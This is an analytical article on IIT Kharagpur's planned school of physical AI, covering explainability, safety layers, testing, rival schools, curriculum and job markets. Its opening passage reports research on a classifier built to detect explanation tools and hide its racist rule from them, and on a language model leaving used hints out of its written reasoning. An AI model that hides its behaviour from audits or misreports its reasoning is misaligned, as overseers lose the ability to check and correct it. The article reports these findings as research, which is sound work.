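Experiments have confirmed Rudin's worry about explanation tools. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues studied tools that highlight the parts of a picture a network supposedly relied on. When they erased everything the network had learned by replacing its trained numbers with random ones, some tools still highlighted almost the same parts. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a deliberately racist classifier that looked harmless when examined with two popular tools, LIME and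 SHAP. These tools test a model on altered data, and the classifier switched to a harmless rule when it detected such data.

Explanations in words can mislead too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions for language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Robot planners that write out their reasoning may also leave out information that affected their plans.

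Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasting model uses data points 28 km apart, and a smaller version does well with points 111 km apart. Many scientists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail around its core. Google DeepMind says that fully explaining the result is still an open research question.

Built-in physics makes some parts of a model easier to explain. If a model estimates that the friction coefficient on a welding tool has risen from 0.3 to 0.4, an engineer can inspect the tool. The solver in NeuralGCM follows textbook equations, but its neural network is as hard to interpret as any other. In a physics-informed network, the residual shows whether an answer obeys the physical law but doesn't explain why the network produced that answer.

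### Keeping a machine within safe limits

Engineers can also leave the AI as a black box and put the science in a separate safety layer. One way is a control barrier function, a formula *h* that measures how far a machine is from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The layer allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. The machine can still approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

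Take a hospital trolley that must stay at least half a metre from a wall. If *d* is its distance from the wall in metres, then *h* = *d* − 0.5. When the trolley moves towards the wall at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes

*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.5)

With *α* = 1 per second, the speed limit is 2 metres per second at a distance of 2.5 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and zero at half a metre. If the AI commands 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the layer reduces it to 0.5, regardless of why the AI chose 1.5. As long as the trolley starts in the safe region and obeys the rule, *h* never falls below its starting value times *e*^(−*αt*), which is always positive.

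The guarantee depends on knowing how the trolley brakes and how far it is from the wall. A real trolley can't change speed instantly. If its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second, or 2 metres if a wet floor halves the braking. The formula for *h* therefore has to include speed and braking. If the sensor's distance reading is 0.6 metres too high, the layer will let the trolley hit the wall.

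Here scientific knowledge clearly improves safety, whether or not it makes the AI more accurate, because someone who understands braking has to write the formula and choose the margins. But nobody can write such a formula for many other kinds of harm, such as giving a patient the wrong advice.

### Uncertainty and testing

To choose a safety margin, engineers need to know how wrong a prediction might be. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In the heat study by Wessel and colleagues, 148 records fell for every 100 implied by the physics ensemble's probabilities, compared with 97 for every 100 implied by WeatherNext 2's, so the learned model was better calibrated. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a different dataset as the truth and found that the physics ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records too often, so measured calibration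 also depends on the reference dataset.

Conformal prediction can produce error margins for any black-box model. For example, engineers could run a weld-strength model on 99 new welds and sort its errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 14 MPa, a margin of 14 MPa either side of the next prediction should contain the true strength at least 95% of the time. The method requires no knowledge of physics, but it assumes that the next weld is made under the same conditions as the 99. A worn tool breaks that assumption, and it may take someone who knows welding to realise that it has.

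Testing can also give assurance without an explanation, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, since that is when 0.9999ⁿ falls to 0.05. At five minutes per trial, one robot would need 104 days of nonstop work. If one trial fails, engineers need about 47,000 trials in total, and they may have to start again after a major software update.

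A safety layer can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, and the layer misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those commands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Engineers can check each part with about 300 failure-free trials, using deliberately dangerous commands to test the layer. This takes about 600 trials instead of 30,000, although confidence in the combined result drops to about 90%. The failures won't be independent if both parts rely on the same dirty camera, so the layer should have its own sensor.

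Prabhat Kumar Mishra's group in the AI department is well placed to do this work. IIT Kharagpur's description of the group doesn't mention barrier functions, but Mishra has spoken on model predictive control, which can enforce similar limits several steps ahead. The group's work on communication links would also help, because safety layers are very sensitive to delays. If a command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, a trolley moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 cm before it responds. Testing a layer on a small robot with 300 dangerous commands, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours.

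## Is it India's first school of physical AI?

Kharagpur's claim to be first is wrong on an ordinary reading. IIT BHU, in Varanasi, set up a School of Physical AI and Autonomous Systems in July 2026, more than three months before Kharagpur announced its own school. Kharagpur's school could still be first in a narrower sense, mainly because it would contain a department that already teaches.

In PTI's report, carried by Business Standard, the institute said that it would establish "India's first dedicated academic school focused on Physical Artificial Intelligence". PTI did not mention IIT BHU, but it attributed the claim to the institute. Rediff was less careful in titling its report *IIT-Kharagpur Pioneers Physical AI With New School* (2026), since another IIT already had a school in the field.

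### The school in Varanasi

The dates come from a list of staff notices, IIT (BHU) Varanasi's *Latest News (2026)*. The institute announced the school's establishment on 15 July and its chairman and coordination committee on 18 July. In the same week it set up a centre for electric transport with a single coordinator, so it seems to have chosen the word "school" deliberately. The list also includes bank-deposit tenders and staff housing rules, so Kharagpur may have missed the news.

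By September, the website of IIT (BHU) Varanasi listed the School of Physical AI in its menu, next to older schools such as biomedical engineering and materials science. A table on the same page named the heads of the four other schools but not this one, perhaps because it has a chairman instead of a head, or because nobody had updated the table. The school's own page describes its aims in two sentences and names no professors, degrees or donors.

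The Varanasi school may be little more than a committee at this stage, but Kharagpur had no public committee when it claimed to be first.

| | IIT BHU | IIT Kharagpur |
|---|---|---|
| First public notice | 15 July 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Status | Established, according to the institute | Planned under an MoU |
| People in charge | Chairman and committee | Nobody named |
| On the institute's own list of schools | Yes, by September | No, as of November |
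| Private money | None mentioned | ₹22.5 crore promised |
| Department inside it | None mentioned | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| New degrees | None mentioned | Promised, but not named |

### What Kharagpur could still claim

"First" could mean the first school announced, the first formally set up, or the first to have students. IIT BHU announced its school and formally set it up before Kharagpur. Which school will have students first is not yet settled, but Kharagpur has a good chance. If IIT-Kharagpur approves the school and moves its AI department into it, the school will have undergraduates and doctoral students on its first day, though they will have enrolled for degrees in AI, not physical AI.

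The word "dedicated" does little to support Kharagpur's claim to be first. Kharagpur counts autonomous systems as part of physical AI, so it can't easily argue that the Varanasi school is less dedicated for including them in its full name. Kharagpur's school is arguably the less dedicated of the two, because its only certain component is a general AI department whose projects include law and finance.

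The term "academic school" excludes many rivals, such as laboratories, research centres and startup incubators, but not IIT BHU's school in Varanasi, unless a school must have its own degrees or teaching staff. The Varanasi school doesn't clearly meet that stricter definition yet, and Kharagpur's school is still only planned.

The best defence of the claim is that Kharagpur defines "physical AI" broadly. Its definition includes physics-informed machine learning, digital twins and AI-run experiments, while IIT BHU's description covers only machines that perceive and act. Kharagpur may well be the first Indian institute to plan a school that covers all of these. But few readers of the headline would guess that the claim depends on a wider definition than usual.

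Kharagpur's planned school could fairly be called India's second school of physical AI, and probably the first with a teaching department.

### A country full of firsts

Indian universities often claim to be first in AI. Universal Business School launched what it called the country's first AI university, according to a press release carried by ThePrint (*Universal AI University, India's 1st AI University launched by Universal Business School*). Symbiosis, a private university, announced what it described as India's first "dedicated" AI institute in another release carried by ThePrint (*Symbiosis International (Deemed University) Launches India's First AI-Focused Institute*). In July 2026, the state of Karnataka was pushing for India's first *public* AI university (Rao, 2026, *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres*).

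All three claims could be true, because each adds a different qualifying word. The field is also young enough that a new school can still be the first of its kind in many ways. Before 2020, Indian colleges mostly taught AI as a specialisation within computer science, according to Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras. The national regulator for technical education then approved separate degrees in AI and data science, and many universities created departments to teach them.

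Being first is more informative to applicants when a program has a track record. IIT Hyderabad started a BTech in AI in 2019, five years before Kharagpur did, so applicants can look up its graduates' careers. They can't do that for either school of physical AI.

### Laboratories and courses with the same label

Other Indian institutions were using the phrase "physical AI" before October. In July, Arduino, which makes cheap circuit boards for students and hobbyists, opened a laboratory at IIT Delhi as part of a programme called "Physical AI for All". India Education Diary's *Arduino Sets Up the Arduino Invention Lab at IIT Delhi* (2026) says the laboratory is inside the institute's existing Student Innovation Lab. It is for "edge AI", which means running a trained model on a small device, such as a sensor or a toy robot, rather than sending its data to a distant computer.

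This laboratory is not a rival to Kharagpur's school, because a school decides what students study, hires their teachers and examines them, while a laboratory provides space and equipment. The students who use an innovation laboratory belong to other departments, and their degrees don't depend on it.

The same goes for several larger projects. In September, IIT Madras opened a construction robotics laboratory with the engineering company Bechtel. It cost ₹3.30 crore, about a tenth of Kharagpur's ₹35 crore, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras with Bechtel India launches ₹3.30 crore construction robotics lab* (2026). Columbia Engineering, in New York, has a joint centre with IIT Bombay for AI in manufacturing. ANI's *Himachal* (2026) reported that Shoolini University, a private university in the Himalayan foothills, launched a robotics and AI centre with a robot company in April.

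Degree courses are closer rivals, because a student can enrol in one. At PSG iTech, a private engineering college in Tamil Nadu, the *Department of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* lists a "Focus on Physical AI" among the distinctive features of its degree. Students take theory and laboratory courses in robotics and AI from the first year. The college was advertising this by July 2026. Kharagpur's claim still technically holds because PSG iTech calls its unit a department, but the difference hardly matters to an 18-year-old who wants to study physical AI.

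### Rivals under older names

Many more institutions teach the subject without calling it "physical AI". K J Somaiya College of Engineering's *Bachelor of Technology in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* describes a degree meant to close the gap between mechanical engineering and information technology. Delhi's IP University introduced an MTech in robotics and AI for 2026–27, according to The Pioneer's *IP University launches M.Tech in Robotics, AI from 2026*. A college in Indore started a 30-seat bachelor's degree the same year, according to Free Press Journal's *Indore's SGSITS Rolls Out Undergraduate Programme In Robotics And AI* (2026).

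Indian research groups have worked in this field for longer. The Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru and IIIT Hyderabad both have well-established robotics research. According to Plaksha University's *Robotics Engineering*, the private university in Punjab has a laboratory that works on underwater vehicles, drones and foundation models for robots, which are large general-purpose networks like π0.7. IIT BHU also had a robotics course before its new school. Careers360's *19 faculty members enroll for IIT BHU certificate course* describes a six-month programme for college teachers, with eight instructors and a dedicated laboratory. The institute's precision engineering hub ran the programme and might be a source of staff for the school.

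IIT Kanpur has the strongest rival claim based on the work its school does. It says its Wadhwani School of AI and Intelligent Systems aims to "connect machine intelligence with the material world", which could serve as a definition of physical AI. The school has a robotics centre, a centre for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and a Department of Intelligent Systems. It is hiring, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted three of its papers in 2026. One could reasonably call the school India's first school of physical AI, although it also does a lot of purely digital work.

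Kanpur is also a better guide than Varanasi to how long new degrees take to start. *Finding a Corner for Intelligence*, in the student newspaper Vox IITK, reports that a committee first discussed the new department on 27 December 2024. The plan included a BTech and an MTech in intelligent systems, a double major, and a minor in cyber-physical systems. In autumn 2026, at least 20 months later, the school was still saying on its site that it would "soon" offer undergraduate and graduate programmes. Kharagpur can move faster if it keeps the AI department's existing degrees and changes some courses, but a new degree in physical AI could easily take as long as Kanpur's.

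### The cyber-physical hubs

India's government was funding this kind of work on a much larger scale before any institute named a school after it. The budget of the national mission on cyber-physical systems averages about ₹146 crore for each of its 25 hubs, four times the Kharagpur school's budget. However, these are approved sums, and Yadav and colleagues warn in *Physical AI*, the government's August review, that there is a real gap between what the government approves and what it pays out.

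Several hubs work directly on robots. IIT Delhi's hub develops "cobots", robots that work alongside people, and IIT Hyderabad's works on vehicles that navigate by themselves. The Delhi hub has arranged to open centres at ten other institutions, starting with PES University in Bengaluru in January 2025, according to BioSpectrum India's *IIT-D to launch transformative co-innovation centres in Deep Tech, AI and Robotics* (2025).

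ARTPARK, the hub at IISc, most resembles Kharagpur's plans for industry. Researchers there can use a cluster of graphics chips, 5G test networks, clean rooms, and workshops for building prototypes. ARTPARK picks a few teams from hundreds of applicants and supports them for two to four years while they turn an idea into something customers will pay for. It is also looking into a "Physical AI Commons", which would give teams more shared resources to test and deploy their machines.

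But ARTPARK doesn't set out to produce graduates. Its executive director, Bharadwaj Amrutur, often says its unit of production is an innovation project that aims to become a lasting company. A hub can be a better place than a school to build a robot, but it doesn't help someone who needs a first degree.

Kharagpur's hub, AI4ICPS, blurs this distinction. In 2024 it launched an MTech in AI in which students choose six electives from a list that includes AI for robot autonomy, AI for cyber-physical systems, AI for manufacturing, and machine learning for Earth system science. CRN India's *IIT Kharagpur launches M.Tech in AI & CPS-PRAYAS* says the institute's AI centre (now the AI department) and other departments offer the courses. This looks like the MTech the new school would inherit. A Kharagpur student could have put together a decent master's degree in physical AI two years before the institute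 announced the school.

The hub also planned to support twenty entrepreneurs each year, each for one year, and to help two startups get from a laboratory prototype to testing in realistic conditions. The Physical AI school also wants to work with startups, and it would save a lot of money by sending them to the hub instead of building a second incubator.

### How it compares with the AI schools at other IITs

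Kharagpur is also not the first to plan a donor-funded AI school. The table lists the main AI schools and departments at other IITs. It omits staff numbers because these schools often share professors with older departments, which would make a simple count misleading.

| Unit | Started | Donor, with the gift where the amount is known | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT Hyderabad, Department of AI | 2019 | No naming donor | BTech, MTech, PhD |
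| IIT Delhi, Yardi School of AI | 2020 | Anant Yardi, $10 million (about ₹75 crore at the time) | MTech, PhD |
| IIT Guwahati, Mehta Family School | Early 2020s | Mehta Family Foundation | BTech, PhD |
| IIT Roorkee, Mehta Family School | Early 2020s, as a centre | Mehta Family Foundation | BTech, MTech, PhD |
| IIT Ropar, School of AI and Data Engineering | Early 2020s | No naming donor | BTech |
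| IIT Madras, Wadhwani School | 2024 | Sunil Wadhwani, ₹110 crore | BTech, MTech, PhD |
| IIT Kanpur, Wadhwani School | 2025 | Wadhwani Foundation | Planned |
| IIT Kharagpur, Benjamin Gupta School | Planned | Gupta family and an anonymous alumnus, ₹22.5 crore | From the AI department |

The private gifts to Kharagpur's school come to about a fifth of Sunil Wadhwani's gift to Madras and 30% of Yardi's to Delhi. The institute's own share brings the total to ₹35 crore, which is still less than a third of the Madras gift. Delhi's gift also came in 2021, when the same amount would have bought more. If anything, these figures understate Kharagpur's disadvantage, because robots and laboratories cost more than the computers and data that a general AI school needs.

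Madras and Delhi have chosen broad subjects. IIT Madras' *Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* mentions, for instance, a centre for a national AI system for education. Kharagpur can't match that breadth with a gift one-fifth the size, so a narrower subject makes sense.

IIT-Kanpur was clearer than IIT-Kharagpur about what its donor would pay for. Ajay Kela, who runs the Wadhwani Foundation, said the foundation's money would go towards buildings, long-term programmes, scholarships and help for student entrepreneurs. Kharagpur has two private gifts, and could spend one on laboratories and the other on people.

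Private universities have followed the same model. Plaksha University has a school of AI and computer science named after Harish and Bina Shah. It offers a one-year master's degree in AI and partners with the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school.

### Programmes abroad

China has gone furthest towards making the subject an ordinary undergraduate degree. In 2025, seven of its universities, including Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang, applied to the education ministry to open a major in "embodied intelligence". Beijing Institute of Technology planned to admit 120 students a year, more than twice as many as Kharagpur's AI degree takes. A shared title helps employers know what graduates have studied. Graduates would also have places to work, since China had well over a hundred humanoid-robot makers by 2026, according to Yadav and colleagues.

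India has no standard title or syllabus for physical AI. An employer may find that one graduate from Kharagpur, Varanasi or PSG iTech has studied fluid dynamics, another has studied drones, and a third has studied factory robot arms. The three institutions could reduce these differences by agreeing on a common set of introductory courses.

In 2025 the South Korean government fast-tracked two regional physical AI programmes, in Jeonbuk and South Gyeongsang, in which universities are to work with manufacturers on AI for production lines. It plans to spend about 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) on each, well over a hundred times the funding for Kharagpur's school. South Korea also has more than 1,200 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, while India has between five and seven. A Korean professor who needs data from working robots can probably get it from a nearby factory,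 but Kharagpur would have to look harder or build its own test line.

Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh shows what a school of this kind can grow into. It opened in 1979 and now offers degrees from bachelor's level to PhD. At its separate engineering centre, full-time engineers build and test large machines for companies and government agencies. These engineers matter because professors and students rarely have time to keep a self-driving tractor running for months. PTI's report on the Kharagpur school mentions no permanent engineering posts.

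Carnegie Mellon spent decades on research and graduate teaching before it opened an undergraduate major in robotics. By then it had plenty of machines for undergraduates to work on and people who could repair them. Kharagpur, by contrast, already has undergraduates, with 50 more joining every year, but still has to acquire the robots.

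## Whom the school would train, and for what work

The school is meant to teach students, researchers and working professionals from fields as different as engineering and medicine, according to PTI's report in Business Standard. The institute has not published a syllabus, so we can only infer the curriculum from the AI department's current courses and from what work on physical systems requires.

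### What they would need to learn

The department's BTech covers engineering foundations, computing, mathematics, and basic and advanced AI, according to IIT Kharagpur's *B.Tech in Artificial Intelligence*. Electives cover large language models and uses of AI in fields such as farming, healthcare and robotics. If robotics is only an elective, some students will probably graduate without having worked with a robot.

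According to IIT Kharagpur, the first semester of the MTech includes seven hours of lectures a week on machine learning and the mathematics behind AI, plus six hours in two laboratories. The laboratories are for machine learning and data engineering, so students presumably spend that time at computers. The electives or the year-long project may give some of them more contact with equipment.

The biggest gap in an AI graduate's training for physical AI is probably control theory. Suppose a furnace is 20°C too cold, and once a minute a controller corrects the temperature by the full error, using a reading that is one minute old. The first correction brings the furnace to the right temperature, but the controller then acts on the old reading and adds another 20°C. The furnace goes on swinging between 20°C too hot and 20°C too cold. If the controller corrects only a quarter of the error each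 time, the furnace is about 2°C short after five minutes and never overshoots. A better neural network for reading the temperature would not stop the swings, because the first controller's readings were already accurate but arrived late.

Mechanics and sensing also matter, because a student who has only used tidy datasets may not know that a force sensor can drift as it warms up, or that a robot arm bends slightly under a heavy load.

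Other institutes offer some of these subjects to AI students. IISc's *M.Tech. (AI) Curriculum 2025* lists a robotics course with a practical component and a course on the dynamics of linear systems, which covers the mathematics of the furnace. IIT Hyderabad's *B.Tech Curriculum* includes fluid dynamics and classical mechanics among its science options, subject to approval by the departments that teach them. MITS Gwalior's tentative plan for a degree in AI and robotics includes electives on robot arms, control and how sensors are made. Kharagpur could copy Hyderabad's approach fairly cheaply, because other departments could teach the courses.

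The other groups have different gaps. The table is an estimate based on what each group usually studies.

| Group | Probably knows already | Would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| AI undergraduates | Programming, statistics, neural networks | Mechanics, control, sensors, time with machines |
| Mechanical and electrical engineers | Mechanics or circuits, some control | Machine learning, work with large datasets |
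| Physicists and chemists | Differential equations, laboratory practice | Software engineering, testing of learned models |
| Biologists and doctors | Living systems, patients, clinical evidence | Programming, linear algebra, basic sensing |
| Working professionals | One industry's machines and failures | Whichever of these they lack, in short blocks |

The department already adjusts its teaching to students' backgrounds. IIT Kharagpur's *Curriculum for Minor Program in Artificial Intelligence* has one set of core subjects for students of computing, electronics and electrical engineering, and another for everyone else. Both groups choose from the same electives. The school might need a further division, because the second group includes both mechanical engineers, who have studied a lot of mathematics, and biologists, who may have studied little since high school.

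### What employers are buying

India installed almost 10,500 industrial robots in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, and ranked sixth in the world, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Growth had been only 7% in 2024, when India installed 9,120 robots, according to the federation's previous report, *India Rises to Sixth in Global Factory Robot Installations* (2025). Installations have grown by an average of 27% a year since 2020, which implies a total of only about 3,200 in 2020.

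India accounted for under 2% of the more than 600,000 robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025. China installed about 34 times as many as India.

Robot sales are also a poor measure of demand for physical AI graduates. The car industry took 45% of India's new robots in 2024, according to The Robot Report. Many of these robots presumably weld or paint by repeating a fixed program, so factories need automation technicians to install them more than they need neural network specialists. But the figures cover only industrial robots, so they leave out possible employers that make drones, farm machines or surgical robots.

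Driverless cars are unlikely to create many jobs in India soon, because the Motor Vehicles Act, 1988 requires a driver to keep "effective control" of a vehicle, which in practice rules out cars at Levels 4 and 5 (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, IIT Madras white paper, 2026). Indian engineers can still develop such cars for other countries, or work on driver assistance.

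Small factories may be a better market. India has roughly 63 million small and medium-sized businesses, and few can afford the most advanced AI. But Ravindran and colleagues report that vendors already sell them cameras that spot defects and sensors that pick up the vibration of a worn bearing before it fails. Around Chennai, shared centres reportedly let small car-parts makers use equipment that none could buy alone. The vendors claim large savings, but nobody has independently audited the figures.

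A workshop with 20 employees probably can't pay an IIT graduate's salary. The graduate is more likely to work for a vendor that supplies hundreds of workshops, while a technician in each workshop learns to read the alerts. A school that wants to serve small factories should therefore consider short courses for technicians as well as degrees.

Little of the hiring data is specific to physical AI. The Federal, citing the World Bank, reported that 5.8% of India's white-collar job listings require AI expertise. That figure covers all kinds of AI, and a robot technician's job might not count as white-collar. Investment data is also incomplete. In 2022, Reliance Industries paid $132 million for a majority stake in Addverb, a maker of warehouse robots near Delhi. The deal was worth about 35 times the school's budget, but one purchase isn't enough to estimate how many engineers the industry will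 hire.

There are more forecasts than measurements, and the forecasts often come from organisations with an interest in the outcome. The International Federation of Robotics, whose members include robot makers, expects worldwide installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. If India kept its present share, it would install about 14,000 robots that year. If its installations kept growing at 27% a year, it would install about 27,000.

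The government's main employment forecast, *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) by its policy think tank NITI Aayog, covers the technology industry more broadly. It starts from 7.5 to 8 million jobs in technology services in 2023 and projects 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as usual, or as many as 10 million if it acts strategically. That means either losing at least a fifth of the jobs or adding at least a quarter, so the forecast is a poor basis for deciding how many students to train.

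Ravindran and colleagues note that the roadmap also projects up to 4 million new AI-related jobs over five years if the country invests in training. NITI Aayog prepared the roadmap with NASSCOM, the software industry's association, and BCG, a consultancy, both of which could benefit from more public spending on AI skills.

### What is happening to young graduates

About 371 million Indians are between 15 and 29 years old, according to Outlook India. Many of the most ambitious have counted on a first job in software, but those jobs have become scarcer. Ravindran and colleagues cite a report that India's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year.

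The figure of 17 is the number of people hired minus the number who left, so firms that hired 50,000 graduates and lost 49,983 other workers would produce the same result. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the cuts in entry-level jobs partly to automation and partly to firms hiring too many people after the pandemic.

The white paper draws on examples from call centres, factories, law, software and other fields, rather than on a survey of young workers. The examples come from published sources, conversations with practitioners and the authors' own experience. The paper sorts them into seven patterns according to why AI changes a job, such as low cost, safety or legal rules. It states that the examples are not a representative sample and that the classification is a hypothesis to test. IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) reported that the centre behind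 the white paper plans systematic reviews and field research with employers and workers.

The white paper also cites a Cognizant and Pearson survey in which 750 human-resources leaders estimated that AI already performs 37% of entry-level tasks in India, compared with 33% worldwide. These figures are based on managers' impressions rather than records of work, and managers may not agree on what a task is. Cognizant sells technology services and Pearson sells training, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. The white paper classes the finding as an industry estimate, a weaker category than measured data.

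Better evidence comes from a 2025 US study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used payroll records covering millions of workers to compare young and older employees in jobs that AI affects to different degrees. Young people in exposed jobs did worse than their colleagues at the same firm. A bad year for the firm alone wouldn't explain that gap, because it may lead to cuts in all kinds of jobs. The job losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

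In August 2026, the same economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the problem seems concentrated among the young.

This method measures what happened to a large group, which a collection of Indian examples can't do, but it doesn't show that young Indians have suffered a 19% loss. Indian wages are much lower, which makes replacing a worker less profitable, but Indian IT firms do a lot of the routine work that AI handles well. India needs its own payroll study. According to a report from Ashoka University, India also lacks good data on which tasks each occupation involves, which is needed to measure exposure to AI.

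IIT placement figures are a weak substitute. A parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that the share of BTech students who found jobs through campus placement had fallen by about ten percentage points across the IITs between 2021–22 and 2023–24. At Kharagpur it fell only from about 87% to 84%. The starting year was during the post-pandemic hiring boom, so some fall was likely anyway. The figures also don't cover the AI degree, which has no graduates yet.

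Junior work also trains people for senior work. An engineer who has fixed a hundred simple faults is better at recognising an unusual one. Ravindran and colleagues ask where future experts will get this practice if AI takes over the simple jobs. They suggest that beginners could learn by supervising and correcting AI, but leave open whether firms will pay for this training.

A physical AI school could provide some of that practice itself by having students repair faulty sensors, find out why a robot dropped a part, and check a model's predictions against a real machine. This would help graduates in whatever engineering job they take, so it is a better reason for laboratory time than any forecast of robot sales.

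### Is physical work safer than desk work?

Many people now advise young Indians to move away from desk jobs. The Week's article describes blue-collar and field jobs as less replaceable by AI, and a commentary in New India Abroad calls low-skill manual work "relatively insulated". Malik and Jain, in *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, also find limited risk of displacement in sectors that employ many people at low productivity.

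There are good reasons for this view. Software for desk work can be copied almost for free, but each extra robot costs money, takes up space and needs repairs. Robots also still fail at many household and factory tasks. In India, low wages protect physical jobs as well.

Low wages protect jobs only temporarily, though. Suppose a robot costs ₹3 million, lasts eight years and needs annual upkeep worth 10% of its price, for a total of ₹675,000 a year. If it works three shifts and replaces three people who each earn ₹180,000 a year, the factory saves only ₹540,000 in wages, so it has no reason to buy the robot. But if the robot's price falls by 20%, to ₹2.4 million, its annual cost falls to ₹540,000, the same as the wages. The three jobs are then at risk, even though the work is just as physical as before.

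Physical AI, the school's subject, is meant to bring that point closer. Ravindran and colleagues expect AI to have a high impact on repetitive weld inspection wherever firms install robots or machine vision, and Kharagpur has already built a system that assesses welds. Hyundai's plant near Chennai uses scanners to help check car bodies. Ravindran and colleagues say the inspector's job there still exists, but has changed from checking the whole car to interpreting the defects the system flags. They don't say whether the plant needs as many inspectors as before.

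Sometimes robots are meant to replace people in dangerous work. The government recorded 498 deaths of workers cleaning sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026. Chennai's water board has used robots for this work since April 2024 and says they cleaned more than 5,000 manholes and storm drains in their first year. Few people would want to protect the old job, but displaced workers still need an income, and no verified national figure exists for how many have retrained as robot operators.

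A job is harder to automate if it takes place somewhere untidy, changes from day to day and has serious consequences when it goes wrong. Repairing machinery in a mine is therefore harder to automate than packing identical boxes, and "physical work is safe" is bad advice if it means any job done with the hands.

The school's graduates would not necessarily do physical work. Someone who trains a neural network to predict blood flow works at a desk and is about as exposed to AI coding tools as other programmers. Graduates who install and test machines on site are better protected for now. A student who starts in 2027 will graduate in 2031 and may work until about 2070, so being able to do what today's robots can't is a weak basis for a career. The ability to learn new machines and recognize their errors should stay useful for longer.

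### Retraining people who already have jobs

The school also aims to help with "professional reskilling", which could mean anything from a weekend certificate to a doctorate. IIT Kharagpur says working professionals in the department's PhD programme must spend a minimum period on campus. This is easier for an engineer whose employer allows the time away than for a technician who can't leave the factory for months.

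Physical AI is a new label, and there seems to be little direct evidence on whether courses in it raise pay. Studies of other training give reasons for caution. In 2017, the economist David McKenzie reviewed experiments in developing countries and found that, on average, only about two of every 100 people offered vocational training got a job they wouldn't have got otherwise.

Some programmes do much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reported in 2022 that several American programmes had raised earnings by between about 12% and 34%. The programmes screened applicants, taught skills that many employers in a particular industry wanted, and helped people find jobs. Most participants were low-paid workers, so the gains may not carry over to Indian engineers who already earn good salaries. Still, the contrast suggests that links with employers matter at least as much as the syllabus.

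According to the Ashoka University report, the extra pay that workers get for more education has been falling in India, so credentials alone won't be enough, and workers need skills they can take from one employer to another. A course on diagnosing faults in sensors and motors would probably teach such skills, but a certificate in one company's robot software might not.

If a course attracts more suitable applicants than it has places, Kharagpur could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners' and losers' pay two years later to find out whether the course works. A study needs about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who get a better job. With 50 places a year, enrolling that many would take seven years. Several IITs could get an answer sooner by pooling their results.

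Most Indian workers are outside the school's intended audience. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025) proposes a national mission, Digital ShramSetu, to give informal workers access to technology and skills, though the proposal isn't evidence that such training works. A course for hospital physicists won't help a street vendor, but the school could contribute teaching materials or train instructors for the mission.

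### Teachers, machines and graduates who leave

The IITs aim for about one teacher for every ten students, so the AI department, with its expected 200 undergraduates and 40 or more PhD students, would need about 24 teachers, not counting those for MTech students. Other departments can share the teaching, but their staff have their own students.

Kharagpur has had trouble filling its posts. In late 2021, the government told parliament that nearly 4,000 teaching posts at the IITs were vacant, about 800 of them at Kharagpur, the most of any IIT. The institute's 151 recent recruits would fill less than a fifth of those 800 vacancies even if nobody had retired since. Staff for physical AI may be especially hard to find, because people who know both robotics and machine learning can earn far more in a company.

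Each student's time on the robots depends on the timetable as well as the budget. If 50 students share five robots in one three-hour session a week, each gets 18 minutes at the controls, or about four hours over a 14-week semester. Buying a sixth robot and splitting the class into three sessions would give each student about an hour a week, or 14 hours a semester. If a small teaching arm costs ₹500,000, six would cost ₹3 million, about 4% of a ₹7 crore annual budget. But the teacher and technician would have to supervise nine hours of laboratory work a week instead of three, so the school would run out of staff time well before it ran out of money for robots.

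Students could start preparing before they arrive, and those who have already wired up a motor would need less help in a university laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Building India's robotics future starts in the classroom* (2026) argues for hands-on robotics in schools, including those outside the big cities.

Many of the best graduates may then leave the field or the country. Prithwiraj Choudhury and colleagues followed the top 1,000 scorers in the 2010 IIT entrance exam and found that 36% had moved abroad, mostly to the United States for graduate study. Among the top 100, 62% had moved. Kharagpur's 16 open AI places go mainly to people in the lower half of the top 1,000. About a third of the scorers outside the top 100 emigrated, and at that rate about five of the 16 would do so. The Federal puts the share of top AI researchers working abroad at 44%.

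Others will stay in India and work in software or finance, for which an AI degree prepares them very well. The department also teaches AI for economics. Students with good offers from banks are unlikely to turn them down just because their school specializes in physical AI. Paid projects with factories and hospitals during the degree might keep more of them in the field, since they would see what the work is like and meet potential employers.
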